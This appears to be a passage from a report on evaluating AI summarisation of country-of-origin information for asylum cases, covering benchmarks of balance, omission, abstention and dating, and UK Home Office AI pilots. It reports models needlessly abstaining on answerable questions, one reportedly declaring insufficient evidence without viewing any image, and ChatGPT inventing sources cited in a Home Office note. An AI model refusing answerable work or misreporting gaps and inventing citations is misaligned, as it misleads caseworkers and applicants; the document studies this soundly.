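The task can also exaggerate disagreement. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) largely reuses Huang and colleagues' prompt, which instructs the model to leave out whatever all the articles agree on. If every source agreed that the air force had bombed the hospital and differed only on the number of deaths, the summary would include the disputed death toll but not the agreed fact of the bombing.

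### Whether the answer suits the disagreement

Cattan and colleagues used CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 questions with about nine search results each, to test whether models respond suitably to different kinds of disagreement. Two annotators independently classified the disagreement in each set of results and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the outcome. The last two columns of the table show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in "thinking" mode, responded as expected when given a plain prompt and when it had to classify the disagreement first.

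| Kind of disagreement | Expected response | Questions | Plain prompt | Classifying first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt | 161 | 78% | 75% |
| Different answers that are compatible | Combine them, without presenting a debate | 115 | 83% | 83% |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Present the debate and summarise each view neutrally | 115 | 36% | 73% |
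| Outdated information or misinformation | Prefer the recent source, or disregard the inaccurate one | 67 | 74% | 76% |

The low score for conflicting opinions matters most for COI. In the failures that Cattan and colleagues examined, models gave only one view or leaned heavily towards it. Classifying the disagreement first doubled the score, which suggests that the model could write a suitable answer but often failed to detect that the sources disagreed. Giving the model the correct classification raised the share of suitable responses by an average of 24 percentage points across all six model set-ups.

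With plain prompts, 59% to 68% of the models' responses suited the disagreement, although the search results supported over 90% of their factual sentences. As with DiverseSumm, a good grounding score did not indicate balance.

Classifying first slightly lowered Gemini's score on questions where the sources agreed. In answering these questions, models often added unwarranted doubts or alternatives. Any test of balance should therefore include some topics where the sources agree, or a model could score well by reporting disagreement everywhere.

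The expected responses in CONFLICTS only partly match the COI rule. When opinions conflict, the response need only summarize each view neutrally, without assessing who holds it or why. When a source is inaccurate, the response should drop it, whereas a COI drafter would often keep a warring party's denial and add a warning. CONFLICTS has only five cases of misinformation, and the published example is a wrong release date for a television series, so it provides little evidence of how models handle a government that lies about a massacre.

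### One-sided answers

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions and 135 questions from specialists in various fields to AI search engines and research agents. The debate questions came from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on controversial issues, and many were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A model then split each answer into statements and, for the debate questions, labelled each statement as for, against or neutral towards the view in the question.

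An answer counts as one-sided unless it has at least one statement for the view and one against it. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and a model judge gives its tone the highest of five confidence ratings. A relevant statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it. The table gives results for research agents as of 27 August 2025. The first two measures cover only the debate questions, while the third covers all 303 questions.

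| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 55% | 15% | 13% |
| You.com Deep Research | 63% | 20% | 75% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63% | 6% | 98% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80% | 11% | 54% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 95% | 0% | 90% |

Nearly all of Copilot's answers were one-sided, even though none was overconfident, which shows how little tone has to do with balance. The figures for unsupported statements are rough, because the judge's verdicts on support correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators. All of these products have since changed.

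The one-sidedness figures are striking because the test is so easy to pass. An answer with fifty statements for a view and one against counts as having both sides. The test can detect a missing side but not false balance, so in the hospital case, "some people blame the air force and others do not" would pass, while a careful account of the UN's evidence that omitted the denial would fail.

Leading questions also make the results harder to interpret. Someone who asks why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels is asking for reasons on one side, so a model that gives only those reasons is partly following the request. A COI drafter would first object to the question, because the EUAA wants terms of reference that examine the relevant sides of a topic. Chatbot users rarely write such balanced questions, so a summary has to add the sides they leave out.

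### Treating political sides alike

AI developers also test their models for political fairness, but most of these tests compare two answers with each other rather than with their sources. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes its own test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and each pair approaches one topic from opposing political positions, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether responses acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused to help.

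Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Only 35% of Sonnet's responses acknowledged opposing views, and Opus had the highest rate of any model at 46%. A model can score high on even-handedness while rarely acknowledging opposing views because two one-sided essays count as even-handed if they are equally good.

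Anthropic tested its own models with its own grader, though GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar test. Graders that agreed did not always interpret the task in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one was pleasant and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

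OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to COI balance. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five wordings that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model graded the answers for five kinds of bias. One of these, asymmetric coverage, means stressing one perspective or omitting others where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for only one side. To apply this, the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, which is much of the difficulty in the hospital case. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. OpenAI left out web search and the choice of sources, so the test cannot show whether an answer reflects a body of evidence.

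Later work has continued both kinds of test. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model acknowledges opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7 does. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan and measures whether a model's tone and helpfulness are consistent between them. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's criteria to requests in different languages and concludes that a model's neutrality shifts with the language. This matters for COI because a researcher and an applicant may ask about the same event in different languages.

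*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) evaluates single answers instead of pairs. Experienced journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped to write its flowchart, which classifies each question as, for example, factual, loaded or normative, and applies different rules to each type. Of four models tested in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on neutrality most often, at 83%, and Grok 4.3 least often, at 70%. Neutral answers were not necessarily accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on neutrality 82% of the time, but only 59% of its answers were free of false claims.

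Treating opposing requests alike can conflict with representing the evidence in proportion. Suppose one user asks a model to argue that the air force bombed the hospital, another asks it to argue that the air force did not, and the evidence supports only one of these claims. A perfectly even-handed model would write two equally detailed and well-supported essays. A model that kept to the evidence would write a strong essay and a weak one, so it would lose marks for even-handedness and could score below a model that wrote two equally bad essays.

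Anthropic's test mostly concerns American politics, where many disputes are about values, so this is not a flaw in the test. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate and to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But a high even-handedness score is not evidence that a model can summarise a disputed attack.

Evaluators can adapt the paired method for country-of-origin information by giving a model the same documents twice, once with the question "Why does the air force bomb hospitals?" and once with "Why do activists falsely accuse the air force of bombing hospitals?" Both summaries should contain the same facts and give each account the same weight. If the weights differ, at least one summary is out of proportion, though matching summaries may both be wrong. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5's research agent gave one-sided answers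 to opposite versions of the same debate question.

### The requirement

To be balanced, a summary must include the contradictions in the evidence, which an assessor can check, and give each side the right weight, which takes judgement to assess.

The checkable part covers every material contradiction in the sources. For each one, the summary must:

1. present the conflicting accounts together;
2. attribute each account to its source;
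3. give a reason to trust or doubt each source on this point.

Before any model writes a summary, the evaluator lists the material contradictions in a fixed set of documents. Two accounts contradict each other if they cannot both be true, and the contradiction is material if choosing one account over the other would change the answer to a core question. For example, a disagreement about whether the air force or the rebels bombed a hospital is material, but a disagreement about whether the bombs fell at 9.00 or 9.10 usually is not. If one account comes from a dubious source, the evaluator also decides in advance whether that account is relevant enough to list. The list should normally include a government's response to an accusation about a core event.

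The score is:

contradiction coverage = material contradictions that meet all three conditions / all material contradictions on the list

This fraction is useful for comparing tools, but a single summary should pass only if it reaches 100%, because any contradiction it omits may be the one that decides someone's claim. A summary should also fail if it reports a disagreement that is not in the sources.

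Software can help draft the list. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 2,293 claims with documents, it recognised 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict for only about 2% of the other claims. But at a 90% recognition rate, if its errors were independent, it would find all the contradictions in a set of ten only 35% of the time, so someone still has to read the documents.

The other part of the requirement is to weight each account in proportion to the evidence for it. The table applies both parts to the hospital case.

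| Wording | Contradiction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "The air force bombed the hospital" (UN report cited) | Fail: no denial | Close to the evidence |
| "The UN says that the air force bombed the hospital, and the ministry says that it did not" | Fail: no reason to trust or doubt either source | Fail: false balance |
| "The ministry, which keeps records of every flight, denied bombing the hospital. UN investigators, who interviewed survivors, disagreed" | Pass | Fail: the ministry looks better informed, and the bomb fragments are missing |
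| "UN investigators who visited the site concluded that the air force had bombed the hospital, based on bomb fragments and interviews with 14 survivors. The ministry denied this but published no evidence" | Pass | Pass |

An evaluator can check whether a summary gives the evidence its proper weight by comparing what its readers believe with what careful readers of the sources believe. Several assessors read all the documents and separately estimate how likely it is that the air force bombed the hospital. Other people, who do not know the case, read only the summary and make the same estimate. If the assessors average 95% and the summary's readers average 55%, the summary has made strong evidence look weak. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable.

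Asking a model judge whether a summary is proportionate takes less effort but is less informative. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), models rated the neutrality of encyclopedia articles using a definition that required them to present viewpoints "fairly and proportionally". When the researchers removed the definition from the prompt, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The models may already have been applying a similar definition, but the result also suggests that adding the word "proportionally" to a prompt has little effect. A judge given only the article cannot check the weight it gives each viewpoint against the evidence, so an evaluator should also supply the sources and their assessments.

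People can learn to agree on such judgements if the procedure is detailed enough. Wilde and colleagues' experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on whether answers were neutral, compared with 0.39 on whether individual claims were true. Much of the disagreement about claims was over how strictly to apply the standard, for instance whether the evidence supported "most states". However, the experts judged whether answers favoured a partisan position, which is easier to see in a text than whether the text gives a forensic report enough weight. The full flowcharts are also proprietary.

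Assessors who read the same documents may also reach very different estimates. If one puts the chance that rebels filled the grave at 30% and another at 80%, no single weight is correct, so they should comment on the summary's weighting instead of passing or failing it.

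## Missing and outdated information

Researchers sometimes find no sources on a question. For example, an applicant may say that police shot students at a university in April, and a search may turn up nothing about it. Under the EUAA's rules, this does not necessarily mean that the shooting did not happen. The drafter must state that information is lacking and name the main sources consulted, so that readers can decide how much weight to give the gap. EUAA reports also carry a standard disclaimer that an event may have taken place even if the report does not mention it.

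The Perplexity answer about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute broke this rule by treating a lack of coverage on the Georgian site 1tv.ge as a denial. The journalist who graded the answer, quoted in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, objected that a site with no information on a subject can neither confirm nor deny anything about it.

Human authors can lead readers into the same mistake. In 2020, the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration recommended that the Home Office do enough research, including in languages other than English, to ensure that any "absence of evidence" in its country reports was not a gap in its own knowledge. In its *Response to an inspection of country of origin information (accessible version)* (2020), the Home Office rejected the recommendation and denied that the inspector's example was a knowledge gap, but acknowledged that "silence on a particular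 point risks being interpreted as evidence of absence" and promised to try to be clearer.

### When silence is evidence

Finding nothing can still be informative. It depends on the probability *r* that someone would have reported the event if it had happened, and the probability *f* that the search would have found that report. If we ignore false reports of events that never happened, Bayes' rule gives:

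odds after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − *r* × *f*)

Suppose a caseworker starts with a 50% probability (odds of 1) that police shot the students.

| Situation | *r* | *f* | Probability of a shooting after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free press, thorough search | 95% | 95% | 9% |
| Free press, search in English only | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Closed district, thorough search | 10% | 95% | 48% |

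Finding no report of a shooting is good evidence that it didn't happen only if the press is free and the search is thorough. Nobody can measure precisely how likely the press was to report a shooting or how likely the search was to find the report, but a reader who knows where the researcher looked can at least tell a thorough search from a poor one.

"No shooting took place" would therefore be wrong, and "there are no reports of a shooting" is too strong because the search may have missed some. An acceptable notice might read: "A search of ecoi.net and two national newspapers on 3 June 2026, in English and French, found no report of the shooting. Journalists work freely in the city." The EUAA requires details about press freedom only when researchers find a single source, but those details are just as useful when researchers find no source.

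### Why citation checks miss omissions

A citation check tests whether sources support the sentences in a summary, so it can't detect facts the summary leaves out. A summary could omit the only forensic report on a massacre and still score 100% for citation recall, which counts only the sentences in the summary.

Statements about gaps are also hard to check this way. No single passage can show that none of the reports mentions a shooting, for example, so an assessor would have to read them all.

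Asking a model judge whether anything is missing is not a reliable way to find omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 pairs of medical consultation notes, each with a correct note and a version in which a fact had been omitted, added or altered. Eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions, where guessing would give 50%. When a judge saw one note at a time, as it would in practice, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones.

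The judges did better, though they still missed most omissions, when a model first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version found 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of complete notes. Another found 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing for errors caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, about the same as for other errors.

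### Listing what a summary must contain

To test for omissions, an evaluator can read the documents and list the required facts before any model writes a summary. A fact is required if leaving it out would change the answer to a core question. The score is:

fact coverage = required facts in the summary / required facts on the list

The assessor then only has to look for one named fact at a time. Most of the difficulty lies in drawing up the list.

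Summaries written by professionals can also leave out facts. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind in the collection for which they give a breakdown. COI reports go through much more review than a doctor's notes, but an evaluator should still build the list from the original sources rather than copy it from a professional's summary.

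Models are also unreliable at writing such lists. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models were much better at judging whether an item belonged in a set than at listing all the items, and that most of their errors were omissions. Models that reviewed the lists caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. The models mostly wrote their lists in one attempt, without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning closed the gap when a simple rule defined the set, such as words containing a double letter, but no such rule defines the facts a caseworker needs. It is safer to have two people draft lists separately and then combine them.

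They also need a written definition of what is important. When two models graded the importance of medical details without one, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.18. With written criteria, a different pair reached 0.66.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice missing text when they can see the original. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then gave models both versions and asked what was missing. The F1 score they used penalises both failing to spot missing lines and wrongly reporting lines as missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 71%. Three other models, asked to find inserted lines instead, scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

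Fu and colleagues suspect this happens because a model's attention mechanism, which relates each part of a text to the others, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 36% on average. A COI tool could do something similar by giving the model a heading for each question in the terms of reference and requiring an answer or a notice of a gap under each.

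AbsenceBench's scores date from 2025, but more recent models still overlook missing parts of images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pictures edited so that an essential part of an object was not visible. The models recognised this in 40% to 70% of the pictures, compared with 98% for people.

A perfect score on AbsenceBench would not show that a model can spot a bad omission in a summary. Ordinary file-comparison software can find a deleted line, but a summary rewrites its sources and is supposed to leave out most of their content, so someone still has to decide which omissions matter.

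### Whether models admit that they cannot answer

Abstention tests measure whether a model declines to give a definite answer when it has no basis for one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have false premises or lack essential details, and others have no known answer. A response can count as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question, so one that properly notes missing information would pass.

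Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average. Some expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) also measured this problem in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. A version of Qwen3 that they trained on questions with missing information detected that something was missing 78% of the time but abstained only 64% of the time. Training models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it nearly closed this gap.

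These were mostly older or smaller models. Current models often abstain when they should, but some also abstain when an answer is available. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that answer questions from satellite images. It includes 12 questions with insufficient evidence, which each model attempted three times. The last column of the table covers answerable questions about recognising land features.

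| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on answerable recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 runs | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 runs | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 runs | 43% |

When GPT-6 Astra needlessly reported insufficient evidence, it had made a median of two tool calls, and in 95% of these cases it had not viewed an image. A COI tool that did this could make a failure to search look like a lack of reports, and readers could not tell the difference unless the summary described the search.

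A model may also abstain often without recognizing when information is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions with and without the correct answer among the options. When the correct answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Replacing it with a wrong answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

An evaluator should ask each question twice, once with the document that contains the answer and once without it. A tool passes if it answers the first time and reports a gap the second time. Testing only unanswerable questions would reward a tool that never answers.

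### Three dates

EU law requires asylum authorities to obtain "precise and up-to-date information" and to consider the facts at the time of the decision. EASO notes that even a high-quality report may be out of date because of later events, which is no reason to consider its author unreliable.

Suppose a human-rights group interviews former prisoners in 2023 about beatings in 2022 and publishes its report in 2025. A model finds the report in June 2026 and writes, "A 2025 report describes beatings in the prison." This makes the evidence seem three years newer than it is. The summary should give the dates of the beatings, the report and the search. A reader in December needs the search date to know that the summary doesn't cover anything published since June. The introductions to EUAA reports similarly state the period the information covers and when the research took place.

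Old information can still be relevant. If an applicant fled in 2022, the caseworker needs evidence from that year to check her account and current evidence to judge what would happen if she returned. A summary that omitted everything old would make her account harder to check.

Reports written by people also go out of date. The same 2020 inspection recommended that the Home Office review every country note at least every two years. The ministry refused, citing tight finances and potentially limitless demand for country information. If a note is clearly dated, readers can at least see that it may no longer be right.

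### How models handle superseded information

The BBC and EBU's toolkit includes several answers that were out of date when the assistants gave them. In May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle's Swedish-language service that Francis was the current pope, although the source it cited reported that he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Checking the citation would reveal this error, but it would not reveal that Copilot's answer about NATO was outdated, because that answer matched its source. In June 2025, Copilot also wrote that NASA astronauts stuck in space were expected to return in February, but they had already returned.

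Models can have the same problem when they answer from memory. AbstentionBench includes questions whose answers changed after a model's training data ended. On these questions, models that gave more correct answers overall tended to abstain less often.

The more recent *FinCutBench* (2026) tested models' financial knowledge with questions about January to September 2026 and let them choose "I don't know". GPT-6 Astra chose it 96% of the time and got 98% of its remaining answers right. When it had to choose one of the four options, it was right 54% of the time, so abstaining also meant giving up many correct answers. GPT-5.6 Terra chose "I don't know" 64% of the time but got only 52% of its remaining answers right.

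A COI tool should take its facts from dated documents, so it also needs a test of whether it can tell which document is current. CONFLICTS, the benchmark by Cattan and colleagues, includes some outdated search results. For COI, an evaluator could write cases such as these:

| Documents about checkpoints on a road | What the summary should report |
|---|---|
| A 2023 report of 12 checkpoints and a 2026 report that the army has removed them | No checkpoints in 2026, with the earlier number marked as past |
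| A 2023 report of 12 checkpoints and a 2026 article that quotes it | 12 checkpoints in 2023 |
| A 2023 report of 12 checkpoints and nothing newer | 12 checkpoints in 2023, with a notice that the search found nothing newer |

A model that always preferred the latest publication would pass the first case but fail the second. One that discarded all old reports would fail the third.

### The requirements

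A summary has to meet three requirements:

1. **Gaps.** For each core question that the sources do not answer, the summary states this, names the main sources consulted, and gives the languages and date of the search. It does not present silence as a denial.
2. **Dates.** It dates every time-sensitive fact by when the fact was true, and adds the publication date if the difference could mislead. A fact is time-sensitive if it may have changed and the change would affect the answer to a core question.
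3. **Superseded facts.** If a newer source shows that a fact has changed, the summary gives the newer information as current and marks any older information it keeps as past.

The first requirement is stricter than the EUAA's rule, which does not require each notice of a gap to state the languages or date of the search. The languages and date affect how likely the search was to find a report.

| Requirement | What the assessor needs with a fixed set of documents | What the assessor needs when the model searches the web |
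|---|---|---|
| Gaps | The summary and all the documents | The summary and the search record |
| Dates | The summary and its cited sources | The summary and its cited sources |
| Superseded facts | The summary and all the documents | The summary, the search record and a fresh search by the assessor |

A model given a fixed set of documents should report information as missing only from those documents, because it has not looked anywhere else. If the model searched the web, the assessor can check any reported gap against the search record. A summary that reports finding nothing on ecoi.net should fail if the model never searched there. When a summary includes an outdated fact, the assessor can use the record to check whether the model found a newer report and ignored it, but needs a fresh search to find newer reports that the model missed.

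## How human reports and the UK Home Office's AI tools meet the rules

An error rate for model summaries is hard to judge without one for human-written reports. A tool that got a tenth of its footnotes wrong would be no worse than the professional country reports caseworkers already read if those had the same error rate, but a hundred times worse if only one in a thousand of their footnotes were faulty. Nobody appears to have measured the error rate in professional reports. The closest evidence comes from the UK, where an independent inspector has examined how caseworkers use country information and asks outside experts to review the Home Office's country notes.

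### What UK inspectors and reviewers found

The most useful counts concern decision letters. In *The use of country of origin information in deciding asylum applications*, Vine reported on his 2010 and 2011 inspection as chief inspector of the UK Border Agency. He asked for 100 randomly selected files on applicants from Afghanistan, Albania, Bhutan, Iran and Uganda. The agency produced only 84, and 13 lacked essential documents or a full interview. The remaining 71 files comprised 52 refusals and 19 grants.

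| Fault | Cases | Share, as Vine gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective use of country information, or assertions that the evidence did not justify | 12 | 17% |
| Country information that was at best tangential to the claim | 7 | Over 13% |
| Poor references | Not given | 33% |

Vine describes the first two figures as shares of refusal letters. Seven is 13% of the 52 refusals, but 12 is 17% of all 71 files. If all 12 cases were refusals, the first share should be 23%. The poor references included dead links and sources the inspectors could not find.

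A caseworker who condenses a long country report into a few sentences of a letter does much the same job as a summarising tool, so these letters are a fair comparison in that respect. However, a refusal letter has to justify a decision, which gives its writer a reason to be selective. The sample is also small and old, and Vine did not examine whether the country reports were accurate.

He did find that the agency's policy documents sometimes contradicted its country reports. Caseworkers were using the policy documents as a short summary of conditions, so he recommended removing the country information from them. But the Home Office's notes now combine country information and policy assessments in one document. In 2014, the Home Office merged two teams into the one that writes these notes, cutting 24 posts to 15. By 2020, it had raised the number to 20.

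Later critics made similar complaints but gave no counts. ILPA (2017), an association of immigration lawyers, complained of factual errors, outdated guidance and selective use of information. In 2020 an expert reviewer marked several notes for urgent or priority action. The team updated most of them within three months, according to EIN, a British immigration-law information service, but one was still outstanding that October. Other reviews have been favourable, and the Home Office (2022) described one set as "generally complimentary".

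The most recent reviews cover Afghanistan and Colombia. An advisory group considered them in December 2025, and ICIBI published them the following June as *Inspection report on Home Office country of origin information* (2026). According to EIN's *Home Office country information on Afghanistan and Colombia examined*, Kauthar Menhal found "robust research and use of credible material" in each of the Afghanistan notes. She questioned the Home Office's reluctance to use some older sources, because a lack of newer evidence does not mean a documented problem has gone away.

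Robert Karl, an academic who reviewed the Colombia notes, thought the sources generally good, but in one note he found three that ChatGPT seemed to have invented. The link for one of them and a link in another footnote still contained a redirect from ChatGPT. The Home Office agreed that it should declare its use of AI but not that it should explain the details, arguing that it does not publish its search engine queries either. This comparison is weak because a search engine returns pages that exist, and the more important problem is that somebody cited documents without opening them.

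The Colombia note has at least 104 footnotes, so its three invented sources make up no more than 3% of them if each appears once. A reviewer who checked 20 of 104 footnotes at random would have a 52% chance of missing all three. Software that checks whether every cited document exists would be a better safeguard, and it would work equally well on reports by people and by models.

### The Danish report on Eritrea

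A report can quote a real source accurately and still misrepresent the person quoted. The Danish Immigration Service's *Eritrea* (2014) covers emigration, national service and the possibility of return. Its findings mattered because many Eritreans seek asylum after evading or deserting from national service. Danish officials gathered information in Ethiopia in August 2014, London in September and Eritrea in October, according to UNHCR's *Fact Finding Mission Report of the Danish Immigration Service*.

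Their best-known academic source was Gaim Kibreab, a professor at London South Bank University who had published a book and articles on Eritrea. Most of the others were anonymous. The Local, an English-language news site, calls Kibreab the only named source, though an opinion piece on the site says "all but one" of eight sources in Ethiopia were anonymous.

Kibreab objected as soon as he saw the report. In a letter of 27 November to the Danish officials, published as Asmarino's *Reply to the Report from the Danish Immigration Service's fact finding missions* (2014), he wrote that he had referred them to his work so that they would understand national service in depth. He said the service had degenerated into a "slave-like open-ended obligation". Plaut (2014) reproduced the letter in *Danish official refugee report attacked by academic it quoted* and reported that Kibreab had dissociated himself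 from the report.

He complained about context, telling The Local that the officials had placed him alongside their anonymous sources to strengthen their own viewpoints (*Danish report on Eritrea faces heavy criticism*, 2014). In The Guardian's *Britain refusing asylum to Eritreans on back of discredited report*, he gave the example of a quotation about people he knew who had gone back to Eritrea.

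Two of the Danish officials resigned from the immigration service after what they called a "showdown". One of them, Olsen, told the Guardian that the team should also have interviewed Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the UN special rapporteur and refugees outside Eritrea. After the criticism, the immigration service accepted that people who had left illegally and avoided national service could have grounds for asylum, depending on an individual assessment. But according to the Guardian's headline, Britain then used the discredited report to refuse asylum to Eritreans.

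Checking the range of sources would have revealed that human-rights organisations were missing, and checking how sources were described would have raised questions about the anonymous ones. The misuse of Kibreab's words is much harder to detect. An assessor would need either to read the interview notes to see what the officials had left out or to compare the quotations with his published work.

A model that accurately summarised the Danish report would have repeated the distortion and passed every citation test. When a summary relies on another organisation's report of what someone said, the assessor should therefore check that person's own publications and look for any later objection. This takes time, so it makes sense only for sources on which a core finding depends.

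### Whether the rules make choices look neutral

The Danish report carried the label "Country of Origin Information", which leads readers to expect neutral research. A broader objection to the COI rules is that they make an institution's own choices look neutral. The rules govern how researchers handle evidence, but the institution has already decided which countries to report on, when to do so and what to ask. A drafter can meet all seven standards even if no one outside the institution had a say in those decisions.

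UK practice gives the objection some support. At the time of Vine's inspection, the UK agency wrote full reports on the 20 countries that produced the most asylum applicants and short profiles of another 30, but Bhutan had neither. ILPA complained that reports "follow rather than lead", because the Home Office addresses a risk only once applicants start to raise it.

A review of the Afghanistan notes raised the same concern about conclusions. The advisory group ordered it after the share of Afghan applicants receiving a positive initial decision fell from 98% to 44% in a year, which seemed to coincide with updated notes. The reviewer, Menhal, praised the research but thought that some policy assessments understated the danger it described, and that in several cases the evidence indicated "a well-founded fear of persecution". The Home Office dismissed this as "the reviewer's opinion" and outside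 the scope of the review.

The Home Office has a point about the wording, because a "well-founded fear" is a legal test and COI rules keep legal conclusions out of country research. But if reviewers can examine the footnotes and not the assessment that caseworkers apply, the part that most affects applicants gets the least outside scrutiny. Members of the advisory group suggested letting reviewers challenge any statement of fact in an assessment that they believe is objectively inaccurate. The Home Office would still decide policy, but it could not treat a factual error as policy.

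Defenders of the rules can reply that institutions would make these choices anyway, and that without the rules nobody outside would see them. Published terms of reference let readers ask why a question is missing. A named source who feels misquoted can protest publicly, as Kibreab did, which an anonymous source could hardly do. This is a good defence of traceability and transparency, but both depend on outsiders with the knowledge and time to object, and they do little for applicants whose claims fail before anyone objects.

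The same objection applies to tests of model summaries. An evaluator who supplies a fixed set of documents decides which accounts the summary can include, and a perfectly accurate summary of a one-sided set will get full marks. The evaluator should publish the criteria for choosing the documents and let someone with different interests, such as a lawyer for applicants, propose additions before the test begins.

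### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office has introduced two AI tools for asylum caseworkers, which it developed together. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview. Only the other tool, Asylum Policy Search, summarises country information. It is a chat tool that finds and summarises the ministry's country notes and its answers to caseworkers' country questions.

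The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the 2024 pilots. In each, a test group used the tool and a comparison group worked without it.

| | Interview summariser | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Staff in the test group | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff in the comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
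| Cases logged by the test group | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged by the comparison group | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The Home Office chose the participating units because they were available, so they may not be typical. Staff logged their own cases, and those who liked the tools may have been more willing to answer the survey. The second survey on the interview summariser received only six responses, which the evaluators left out.

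Specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it, and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The designers left transcript references out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search through a document that could exceed 50 pages. Only 42% of survey respondents thought the summaries gave the right amount of information, and 23% of users were not fully confident in them. If the 23% figure comes from the 26 survey responses, it represents six people.

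Nobody asked caseworkers to summarise the same transcripts for the specialists to grade, so the 9% cannot be compared with a human figure. Fox and colleagues checked clinicians' notes and found that human summaries can be poor too.

Users of the policy search tool reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. In the survey, 79% of respondents were confident that it accurately represented the country notes, and 5%, or about two people, were not. Just over half wanted to continue using it.

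The evaluators also used the ministry's quality-assurance system to review a sample of decisions from each pilot. The test and comparison groups had similar shares of satisfactory decisions, so the Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected quality. For the interview summariser, this result covers only summaries that specialists had already approved, so it does not show what happens when a caseworker receives one of the faulty 9%.

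The quality of ordinary decisions was also low. ECRE's *AIDA country report on the United Kingdom* cites a National Audit Office finding that 42% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors". An AI assistant could make its own mistakes without changing that rate. The rate also covers errors in whole decisions, so it is not a baseline for errors in country information.

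### Which rules the evaluation tested

The specialists' review came closest to a proper test of accuracy and omissions, but it covered the interview summariser. There is much less published evidence on the policy search tool.

| COI rule | Evidence from the policy search pilot |
|---|---|
| Statements have references | Users judged information and references sufficient for 82% of queries |
| References support the statements | 79% of survey respondents were confident that the tool represented the notes accurately |
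| The information is relevant | Some interviewees said that the tool helped them find relevant information quickly |
| References lead to the original source | None |
| Inferences follow from the evidence and carry a label | None |
| Sources are suitably varied and described | None |
| Agreement comes from independent sources | None |
| Contradictions appear with reasons to trust or doubt each side | None |
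| Gaps and dates are clear | None |

The 82% combines two questions, so it does not distinguish users who had plenty of references but too little information from users who had the reverse. Users can see whether an answer has references, but they cannot tell that it leaves out a relevant paragraph unless they already know the country note or read it.

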